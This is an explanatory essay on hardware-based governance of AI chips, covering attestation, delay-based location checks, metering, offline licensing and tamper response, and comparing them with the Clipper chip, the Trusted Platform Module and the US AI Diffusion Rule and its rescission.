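# Adopting hardware-based AI governance: who would set the rules, and in what order

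## The proposed chip controls and the parties who would adopt them

Hardware-based AI governance means using features of AI chips, or software tied to them, to show where the chips are, who uses them or what they compute. An AI chip is a processor for machine-learning calculations, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) in a data centre. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones, but those restrictions apply at the point of sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, says that neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who holds a chip after that. Under hardware-based governance, the chip itself would provide some of that information, and some versions would also let an outside party slow the chip down or stop it.

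Chips attract this attention because they are physical objects, each with a location and an owner, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it around the world. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule for them would not affect nearly all other electronics.

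The proposed controls are generally called hardware-enabled mechanisms. Each is a feature of a chip or server, with its firmware or software, that reports on the chip's use or limits it. Firmware is the low-level code that starts and controls a device. O'Gara and colleagues note that where a chip already has the right security parts, a firmware or driver update may be enough to add such a feature without new hardware. This matters a good deal for adoption because an update, unlike a new circuit, can reach the installed base, meaning all AI chips already in use.

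The current proposals grew out of US export controls, and the early ones offered chip makers looser export rules in return for chips that officials could control. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, tightened its limits on AI chips. It also asked for designs that would keep a chip from training large models of concern, and suggested that chips with such designs could be exempt from the controls. In a 2024 RAND working paper, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", in which chips exchange data at high speed only with a few pre-approved neighbours, and a licensing scheme that would throttle a chip whose licence had run out. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argued that controls on the chip would let Washington replace broad bans with restrictions on particular users. It recommended that the Commerce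 Department reward firms that built in such controls by giving them access to export markets.

### Five mechanisms and their readiness

Most of the other mechanisms depend on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its own identity or the state of its software. The maker fuses a private key into the chip at the factory, and the chip signs messages with it. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm which chip a message came from, provided nobody has extracted the private key. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, says that in its version, software on the server collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration while the chip runs, and the chip signs them. The server sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia verification service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass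 or fail. The H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip and the standard example in this literature, has the underlying parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists fused keys, a start-up check for signed firmware and an isolated area for sensitive code. However, Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring tool for data-centre GPUs, offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the H100.

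Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. GPS is poorly suited to this. Its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the price of faking them at about $200. Methods that rely on wifi routers, phone masts or internet addresses depend on infrastructure that an owner can manipulate. IAPS prefers delay-based verification, which times how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. This is precise only to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, but an owner cannot make a signal travel faster than light. It also works on chips now in use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration on H100s, and Nvidia has built its own delay-based software, according to a Reuters report cited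 in PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*.

Compute metering counts the work a chip does. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory traffic, data exchanged with other chips and power draw. But engineers added them for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A meter fit for a regulator would keep its count in a protected part of the chip and sign each reading. It could count clock cycles, which are easy to track and follow the number of operations fairly well. Even a secure meter would cover only one chip, so a developer could spread a training run over several data centres or providers and leave each with an unremarkable total. Secure metering needs new designs, and Ansari noted in April 2026 that no working prototype existed.

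Offline licensing limits the chip as well as reporting on it. The chip works fully only while it holds a valid, expiring licence, which it can check without a network connection. This licence is a short digital message that allows a set amount of computing, and it has nothing to do with an export licence, which is a government permission. O’Gara and colleagues explain how the design would block the obvious frauds:

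- The issuer signs the licence with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, so a forged licence fails.
- The licence carries the identity number of one chip, so the owner cannot copy it to others.
- Licences have rising serial numbers and the chip rejects an old one, so the owner cannot use the same licence twice.

A meter reduces the allowance as the chip runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip slows or stops; in the RAND design, it drops to 1 per cent of normal performance. Intel On Demand, a commercial product that requires customers to buy licences for certain chip functions, works on a similar principle.

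Estimates of how soon licensing could run on existing chips depend on which attackers it must withstand. James Petrie, a compute-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, proposed a minimal version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024). He thought a firmware update could bring it to existing chips within a year if they had certain fairly common security features. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), he conceded that a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point could defeat such firmware. He instead proposed spreading thousands of small security circuits across each new chip, each independently checking for a valid licence. According to Ansari, 10,000 such circuits, at under 40,000 transistors each, would add less than 1 per cent to the area of an H100. The silicon is cheap, but designing the chip,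 making it and waiting for it to displace older ones takes time.

Tamper response protects the other mechanisms from owners with the laboratory equipment to attack the chip. A tamper-evident chip keeps lasting marks of any interference for an inspector to find later. A tamper-responsive chip reacts immediately, for instance by erasing its keys or blowing microscopic fuses to disable itself permanently. The most ambitious design of this kind is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a tamper-resistant processor beside the AI chip that would enforce updatable rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses its use between states. Commercial chip security generally isn't designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, so this mechanism needs new designs too. An enclosure must also let heat escape and give technicians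 access, and a false-alarm rate too low to notice on one chip could repeatedly interrupt a cluster of thousands. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to close the gaps.

How much protection a chip needs depends on who owns it. CNAS distinguished three kinds of owner: those who would spend little on an attack and fear discovery, those who would spend heavily but in secret, and those who would not care who noticed. Existing security features may be adequate against the first kind, but nothing now on sale is adequate against the third, a state with its own chip laboratories. Ansari would accept tamper evidence plus inspections, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards, instead of requiring a chip that nobody can break. That seems the more realistic standard, though it assumes that inspectors can get access.

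Reporting mechanisms are thus closer to use than limiting ones, and Ansari's ratings of 20 mechanisms support this. He rates software-based location checks as near-term, and secure metering and built-in off-switches as still needing research. The measures he calls deployable today are mostly administrative, such as cloud providers' billing records, physical inspections and export controls. His ratings come from published work, not his own tests, so they can lag behind what companies have built privately. Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* makes a similar distinction and suggests that BIS consider a staged compliance delay.

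### Locating a chip by timing its reply

Suppose a server in Singapore is used to check whether a chip is nearby, as its owner has declared. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip could not have known in advance, and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The server then stops the clock and checks the signature. If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than the signal could travel in half that time. That limit is 1,000 km in glass fibre, where light covers about 200,000 km a second, and 1,500 km in a vacuum, where it covers about 300,000 km a second. The round trip also includes the time the chip spent signing, so the true distance is less than the limit.

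The larger figure is the safe one because, although most internet traffic travels through fibre by roundabout routes, a determined owner could use a satellite or radio link for part of the way. A subtler method is to use private "dark" fibre, which avoids congestion and detours. This can fool a system that converts delay into distance using typical internet speeds, though the physical limit still holds.

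Hainan, the closest large piece of Chinese territory, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so the 10-millisecond reply rules out both Hainan and the mainland. It does not show that the chip is in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta, Ho Chi Minh City and Bangkok are all inside the same 1,500 km circle. Timing the chip's replies to other servers would give more circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap.

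A slow reply reveals little about where a chip is. A delay of 40 milliseconds could mean that the chip is in Shanghai, or that it is in the next street on a congested line. A regulator would have to treat the case as unresolved or, as O'Gara and colleagues suggest, assume the worst. Chips near a border are even harder to verify. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out a location in China. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for a US bill on chip location, says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles. A signal takes 0.8 milliseconds to travel that distance and back through fibre, so that accuracy would require a server very close to the data centre.

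Cost estimates have risen. IAPS first estimated that the scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Either sum is trivial compared with the value of the chips. The H100 demonstration ran on rented Google servers, so the system may not need dedicated ones. The chips themselves would need only a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

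Most importantly, the timing test cannot show who is using the chip. An owner in Singapore can rent it to a company in Shenzhen and pass every location check without falsifying the chip's location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) likewise notes that a firm can use computing power abroad without importing a single component. CNAS considers it a merit that the test does not reveal how the chip is used, since this keeps the owner's business private. Identifying the user requires a know-your-customer check, which relies more on paperwork than on chips and obliges a provider to establish who its customer is and who owns that customer.

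The test also depends on the chip's private key staying secret. If an owner can extract the key, a second device in an approved country can respond to the test while the original chip is used elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by its physical quirks instead of a key, and report up to 100 per cent accuracy in small tests. A chip disconnected from the internet can't respond, and some owners disconnect their machines for good security reasons.

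### A short supply chain

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip and writes its firmware. A foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, makes the chip. The lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips come only from ASML in the Netherlands. A server maker builds the chip into a server, and a cloud provider or other data-centre owner buys the server. The user, often an AI developer, may own the hardware or rent it by the hour.

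Very few companies operate at the upper end of this chain. ASML is the only seller of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. According to Ansari, TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated advanced logic manufacturing as of 2023, and fewer than two dozen plants in the world could then make chips below the 14-nanometre class. Nvidia leads the market for AI chips by a wide margin, so a feature it builds in will reach a large part of the world's new AI computing, whether or not the buyers' governments have asked for it. This concentration also gives leverage to the few states where these firms are based. CNAS named Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as the partners Washington would most need. Further down, the chain includes resellers and data-centre companies in many countries, and smugglers usually operate at this level.

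The leverage may not last, because O'Gara and colleagues point out that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own chip projects, and a future rule may have to reach more designers. For features that need new silicon, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If firms started at the end of 2026, wide coverage would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, chips sold without the feature would keep adding to the installed base.

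### How a US export control works

The American export control system dates from the Export Control Act of 1949. CSIS's *Digitizing Export Controls* recounts that it was created to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union. BIS now acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, one of the statutes that *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) examines in connection with tracking chips. The regulations list controlled goods by number, with advanced AI chips under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090.

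Whether the sale of a listed chip needs a licence depends on the chip's destination, recipient and intended use. The regulations sort countries into groups. Some groups contain close allies, and another contains states under a US arms embargo, including China. The destination's group largely determines whether the seller must apply and how BIS will judge the application, from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial. The seller must also check the buyer against the Entity List, BIS's roster of restricted organisations. BIS can refuse a licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions, which are one way it could impose a hardware requirement.

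US export controls still apply after a chip leaves the country. A buyer in Malaysia may need a US licence to re-export a chip to a third country, and the rules can also cover a transfer to another party within Malaysia. The controls also apply to foreign-made chips that contain American components or were made with American tools or software, which includes nearly all advanced chips. An H100 shipped directly from Taiwan to a buyer in Asia is therefore still subject to US law.

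To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do in a second, in trillions, and the 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. The H100's fastest version has a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts each step twice, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast and the TPP comes out the same. The rule of October 2023, Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), rewrote entry 3A090 and set its main threshold at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score.

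### Who sets, builds, operates and checks

Adopting any of these mechanisms involves four jobs, which different bodies can hold. A legislature, an agency such as BIS, or a company through its sales contracts could set the rule. Someone has to build the feature, and if it is inside the chip, the chip's designer does this. The owner of the servers or a cloud provider normally operates it. Someone also has to check the results and act on a bad one.

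In one recent case, a chipmaker both set the rule and built the tool. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The neoclouds will run the tool, which will help verify the identity and location of hardware during BIS inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

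One party rarely has all the powers these jobs require. BIS can make location checks a condition of a licence, but it needs Nvidia to write the H100's firmware, and Nvidia has no power to prosecute violations. Where a single company designs the chip, keeps the reference values and runs the verification service, a government that relies on the pass-or-fail result must trust a firm that profits from the sale. Delay-based location checks make the work easier to divide. An agency could run the timing servers itself, and the maker would only need to supply the chips' public keys and firmware that responds to the servers.

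## The Clipper chip and the Trusted Platform Module

American officials and computer companies have tried before to spread a control by building it into hardware. The Clipper chip, announced in 1993, was a government design for encrypted telephones, and hardly anyone outside government bought it. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip for personal computers, came from an industry consortium founded in 1999, and Windows 11 has required it since 2021. Nvidia cites Clipper as a warning against controls in its own chips, but the attestation it now sells is more like the TPM.

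### How key escrow worked

By the early 1990s, companies wanted strong encryption for calls and data, while police and intelligence agencies feared losing the ability to listen in. The Clinton administration proposed key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key and releases it only under set conditions. On 16 April 1993, the White House (1993) announced that every device would have two keys, held in separate databases.

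The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named the holders. One was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and the other was the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury. Together with NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), it shows how a wiretap would have worked:

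1. Each chip received its own 80-bit key at the factory. The key had two components, one for each holder, and a single component was no help in decrypting anything.
2. For each call, the chip used a temporary session key. It encrypted that session key with its own key, added its serial number, encrypted the bundle again with a "family key" shared by many chips, and sent the result along with the call.
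3. An agency with a lawful wiretap opened the bundle with the family key and read the serial number. It then wrote to both holders, certifying its legal authority and how long that authority lasted.
4. The holders sent their components to the agency, where a special device combined them, recovered the session key and decrypted the call. When the wiretap authority ended, so did the device's ability to decrypt that chip's calls.

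Splitting the key protected users from one corrupt employee or one careless agency. It did little for anyone who distrusted the government as a whole, because both agencies holding the pieces were part of the executive branch.

### A voluntary standard with one large buyer

No law required anyone to use Clipper. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) recounts that the government committed to buying a very large number of devices and hoped the rest of the market would follow. The President directed the Attorney General to buy them with money from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets (White House, *Statement by the Press Secretary*, 1993). AT&T agreed to put the chip in its encrypted telephone.

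In February 1994 the Commerce Department made the design a federal standard. This allowed agencies to ask for escrowed encryption in their purchasing documents without first waiving the existing Data Encryption Standard (DES), but did not require them to. The White House (1994) also announced procedures for exporting products with the chip to most countries. The early proposals for AI chips offered makers much the same incentives.

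The telephone had few buyers. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the government ended up as the only major one, and most of the units it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. Each telephone cost over $1,000 even in quantity. The chip was a small part of that, with an initial price of $16 unprogrammed and $26 programmed, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. The government's larger expense was the escrow system, which it expected to cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. With 10,000 telephones in use, running the system would have cost $1,600 per telephone each year.

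The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) helps explain why federal purchasing had so little influence. A federal standard can shape a private market because companies read it as an endorsement and because agencies cite it when they buy. It works best when producers and users already support its contents. DES had helped sellers of encryption products, but the escrow standard matched nobody's existing practice.

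### The objections and the end of the policy

NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard, and Kehl and colleagues count only two as favourable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of them, so the total partly reflects how well opponents had organised. Seven federal organisations also told NIST they were concerned that it had proposed the standard without details of the escrow system.

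Civil-liberties groups objected that the government would hold the keys to private conversations, and many feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a ban on other encryption. Engineers objected that outsiders could not inspect the secret algorithm. NIST replied that secrecy was essential because anyone who knew the algorithm could build a device that used it without the escrow feature. Companies disliked depending on a single chip supplier and expected to lose foreign sales. A trade association of 26 large computer companies, including AT&T, which was building the telephone, criticised the plan's economics.

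In June 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, published details of a flaw in the Clipper chip that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Kehl and colleagues call this the death blow for the chip.

The administration kept the idea of escrow for five more years. In July 1996 it proposed that trusted private companies hold the keys instead of federal agencies. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* describes an inducement that Vice President Al Gore added in October. For two years, companies that committed to building key recovery, the new name for escrow, could export products with 56-bit keys instead of 40-bit ones. The 16 extra bits multiplied the number of possible keys by 65,536. Export licences would last six months, and a company that made no progress towards key recovery could lose its licence. Eleven companies,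 including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop products with key recovery, and it grew to more than fifty.

France supported the American position at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. An OECD policy paper of May 1997 did not endorse escrow, and the European Commission rejected escrow that October. In September 1999 the White House removed almost all restrictions on exports of retail encryption products of any key length.

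Jarvis and Martin argue that industry's warning about lost foreign markets finally defeated the policy. They interviewed about a dozen participants, out of 55 approached, more than twenty years after the events. The participants disagreed. Richard George, a former technical director at the National Security Agency (NSA), credited court rulings against the encryption rules and the wider public anger over privacy. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel at the time, thought the combination of privacy groups and Silicon Valley was decisive. He also said that nobody had looked closely at the claim about foreign markets. He suggested that the keys for a product sold in Turkey could have been held there, under Turkish court orders. Interviews this late, with people who have reputations to defend, cannot establish how much each cause mattered, but they do show that the claim about foreign markets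 was very influential in Washington even though nobody had tested it.

### The Trusted Platform Module

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in 1999. The Trusted Computing Group succeeded it in 2003 and still maintains the TPM standard. The module began as a separate chip on the motherboard, but many newer computers run it as firmware inside the main processor.

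A TPM records what software a computer loads as it starts. Each piece of start-up code computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the next piece before running it. The TPM then updates a register according to the rule

new value = H(old value followed by the new fingerprint),

where H is the hash function. Software cannot write a chosen value into the register, and changing any piece of the start-up code changes the final result. The TPM can use that result in two ways. It can release a disk-encryption key only when the register holds the expected value, which protects the data if someone steals the laptop or tampers with its software. It can also sign the value and send it to another computer, which is attestation.

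This second use alarmed critics. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, warned in his *"Trusted Computing" Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that software and media companies could use it to decide what people ran on their own machines. Richard Stallman, founder of the free-software movement, called it "treacherous computing". Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation proposed an "owner override" in 2003 that would let owners make the chip send a false report. The consortium did not adopt his proposal but made other concessions to privacy. Version 1.2 of the standard, from 2003, let a chip prove it was genuine without revealing which chip it was. Owners could generally switch the module off.

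TPM adoption began with business laptops. IBM was selling ThinkPads with the chip by 2002, and in November 2006 Microsoft gave buyers a practical reason to want one by releasing Windows Vista to businesses with BitLocker disk encryption. The US Army began requiring TPMs in new PCs in 2006, when they were already on the market, and in July 2007 the Defense Department told its components to buy new computers with version 1.2 or later wherever the technology was available. Because of that condition, manufacturers did not have to design anything new to keep the department's business. The requirement rewarded companies that already offered TPMs, and its effect on the wider market is hard to isolate.

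Microsoft had more influence over ordinary PCs. From July 2016 it required makers of new Windows 10 models to include TPM 2.0, with exceptions for some special-purpose machines. Windows 11, released on 5 October 2021, extended the requirement to existing computers being upgraded to it. Lansweeper, which sells IT inventory software, scanned corporate machines that autumn, 22 years after the consortium's founding, and found that only about half passed the TPM test. Free support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025, which gave owners of machines that still failed the test a strong reason to replace them.

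Most of the lockdown that Anderson feared has not come about through the TPM, but some has. Riot Games, for example, requires Windows 11 users to have TPM 2.0 enabled to play *Valorant*, in order to combat cheating.

Foreign governments accepted the standard with reservations. In 2012 the German government said that owners must keep control of trusted-computing features, and in 2013 its information-security office warned that some users could lose control of their machines if they ran Windows 8 with TPM 2.0. China promoted its own module with Chinese algorithms. TPM 2.0, which became an international standard in 2015, lets manufacturers choose among algorithms, including Chinese ones. The TPM's open specification made this accommodation possible, whereas Clipper depended on an algorithm that the NSA would not disclose.

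### How far AI chips resemble either

Hardware-based AI governance most resembles Clipper in that some of its features would mainly benefit governments rather than the chips' owners. A Clipper telephone gave its buyer good encryption, but the escrow feature served only the police, and buyers could get encryption without it. The TPM protected the owner's data, and the consortium's members could use it to sell computers. Attestation on AI chips has some of this appeal, since a customer who rents a GPU may want proof that nobody has altered its firmware. A location check mainly serves the exporting government, and an offline licence offers the owner almost nothing except permission to buy the chip.

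The mechanisms fall into different groups when sorted by who holds the keys. The private half of a TPM's identity key is meant to stay inside the chip, and the standard gives no government a copy. Delay-based location verification can work the same way. With offline licensing, a foreign buyer would have good reason to ask who holds the issuer's signing key, as buyers did with Clipper. The stakes would be higher because a licence issuer could shut down a data centre, whereas a Clipper escrow agent could help the police listen to a call.

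The markets for encryption and advanced AI chips are much less alike. Encryption is mathematics that a competent programmer anywhere can implement. A trade group's survey in June 1993, cited by Jarvis and Martin, found 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones. No comparable supply of advanced AI chips exists outside the reach of US export controls, so buyers who dislike a hardware control have fewer alternatives. The argument that defeated escrow is therefore weaker for AI chips, but only while Chinese and other rival chips remain scarce or inferior.

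Concentration also makes a compulsory rule easier to apply. In October 1994, while Clipper was failing, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required telephone carriers to make their networks open to lawful wiretaps. The law covered a limited set of regulated companies and authorised $500 million to convert existing equipment, although the National Research Council noted in 1996 that Congress had not yet appropriated any of it. To get the law passed, supporters left out any duty to decrypt what customers had encrypted themselves. AI chips have few designers, so in this respect they look more like the telephone network than the telephones. Their buyers are also few and large, but most are private companies, so a federal purchasing rule would cover only a small part of demand. Some proposals nonetheless treat government procurement as a first step.

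Faster hardware turnover should also help, since data-centre operators replace AI chips within several years. Nvidia could add a feature largely on its own, whereas the TPM needed agreement among dozens of PC and component makers. The TPM's 22 years are therefore a poor forecast for AI chips, but they show how slowly a feature spreads when each owner decides when to upgrade.

Neither precedent gives much reason to expect that AI-chip controls would be secure. The TPM usually protects an owner from thieves and malicious software, and an owner who defeats it generally harms only himself. An AI-chip control has to withstand its owner, and Clipper's designers faced a problem closer to that one. NIST cited estimates that one version of the chip would withstand one to four years of attack by specialised laboratories spending $1 million to $4 million. That was ample protection for a telephone worth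 $1,000, but a large AI cluster costs many times the attacker's budget, and one successful method might work on every chip of the same design.

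## Export licences with security conditions: the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS can make a sale of advanced AI chips depend on how the buyer will guard them, because buyers have fewer alternatives than buyers of encryption had. Its most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and released a formal rescission in November 2026.

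### Country tiers and caps on computing power

US rules already required licences to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also required licences to send the chips to companies based in China and other restricted states, wherever those companies operated. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement to the whole world but eased it according to the buyer's country.

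Companies based in the United States or 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could generally buy advanced AI chips without a licence if they operated in one of those places. They had to certify, among other things, that they would not rent firms from other countries enough computing power to train a frontier model. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 allies. The rule kept the existing near-ban on sales to China, Russia and other states under a US arms embargo. All remaining countries, about 120 by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), fell into a middle tier, where purchases were capped. These included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland.

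BIS set the caps in TPP, added up over all the chips. Dividing by the H100's score of roughly 15,800 turns them into numbers of chips:

| Route for a buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | up to 100,000 |
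| National validated end user, per company per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, per company per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

BIS would approve licences by default up to the country cap and refuse them beyond it. To induce companies to accept security conditions, it offered validated end users much larger allowances. It set these allowances so that an approved company's cluster would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

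The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose weights had not been published. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the core of the model.

### What a validated data centre had to do

A validated end user (VEU) is a buyer approved in advance to receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. BIS created the status in 2007 for trade with China and extended it to data centres in October 2024. The Diffusion Rule divided the data-centre status into two types.

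The universal version was open to companies based in the United States or the 18 allies. One authorisation would let such a company build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed states, but it could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the exempt countries and no more than 7 per cent in any one non-exempt country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed up to 70,000 in Poland, more than Poland's whole allowance under ordinary licences.

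A Polish company would have needed the national version, which covered one country at a time and depended on an arrangement between its government and Washington. Under both versions, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decided which companies to admit, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the procedures, *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*. The committee had to be unanimous to admit a company but needed only a majority to remove one.

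An approved company then had to meet a long set of conditions. Those that BIS attached to the hardware and its surroundings were:

- **Counting.** Every February and August, the company would report how many controlled chips each site held, and account for any that it had lost, damaged, moved or resold.
- **Shipping.** It would use vetted carriers, keep a record of who held the chips at each stage, inspect them on arrival and report theft or tampering within 30 days.
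- **Guarding.** Server areas could have no windows. Each site needed roving guards around the clock, or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.
- **Tampering.** The company had to install "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering", though BIS did not specify any.
- **Disposal.** It needed a verifiable way to wipe and dispose of old chips so that they could not go to a prohibited use.

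The company also had to vet staff with unescorted access and have no ties to the militaries or intelligence services of embargoed states. It had to remove Chinese-made advanced chips and certain Chinese network equipment from its supply chain. Each year, an outside assessor had to certify that its cybersecurity met FedRAMP High, a standard for cloud companies that handle sensitive data for US agencies.

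The tampering clause came closest to requiring a hardware-enabled mechanism. BIS did not require location verification, attestation by the chip or offline licensing. It could inspect a site and its records. Between inspections it would have depended on the operator's own count, so an operator who had secretly resold chips could have kept reporting them as present. A timed location check would have fitted easily into these conditions, because operators already had to report where their chips were.

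### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS argued that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, and that training them required large clusters of controlled chips. Limiting access to those clusters would limit who could train such models. BIS also pointed to public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries with no licence requirement. With a worldwide requirement, the government could see where chips were going and attach conditions to sales that seemed low-risk. The argument depended on computing power remaining a good proxy for what a model can do, and BIS conceded that better measures might emerge.

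Nvidia objected on the day of the announcement. Ned Finkle, its vice-president for government affairs, said the rule would restrict technology already common in gaming computers and would weaken America's lead without improving its security. In February 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked the new administration to drop the caps on friendly countries, arguing that customers who could not count on American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected to the unequal treatment of EU members and said the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

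But the industry was divided. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the rule. It wanted to reduce the largest order allowed without a licence and increase funding for enforcement.

Nvidia and Microsoft stood to lose sales, so their forecasts deserve some caution. The complaint about unequal treatment is easier to confirm from the rule's text, which let an American cloud company enter Poland on one authorisation while a Polish rival had to wait for its government to negotiate. No one knows whether capped countries would have turned to Chinese chips, because the caps never took effect in practice.

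### From non-enforcement to rescission

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 to meet the main requirements on site security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. It wanted to give them time to study the rule and comment. The delay also let a new administration decide whether to keep the rule before anyone had spent much on compliance.

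On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule. It told BIS's enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists the department's stated reasons, which resembled the objections: the burden on industry, the harm to innovation and the offence to countries given "second-tier" status. The same day, BIS issued three guidance documents on diversion, the use of Chinese AI chips and training models for Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that this guidance could trigger licence requirements even though it was not a regulation.

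The formal notice took another 18 months. BIS put the rescission on its regulatory agenda, but CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations checked on 26 August 2026, still contained the data-centre conditions. Until the notice appeared, companies that ignored those conditions had only the agency's announcement to rely on.

The department did draft a replacement. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* says the draft went to other agencies for comment in late February 2026. It would have given quick approval to orders of up to 1,000 GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to disclose their business activities and admit American inspectors. For clusters of 200,000 or more under one owner in one country, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the owner would have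 had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. The draft later disappeared from the government's tracking system without explanation. A US official told Reuters that it never got beyond an early stage.

BIS finally released the rescission on 16 November 2026, inside a new rule on remote access to chips. (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) dates the release to 15 November.) According to The Vanguard USA (2026), BIS acknowledges in the new rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The new rule was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, expected on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

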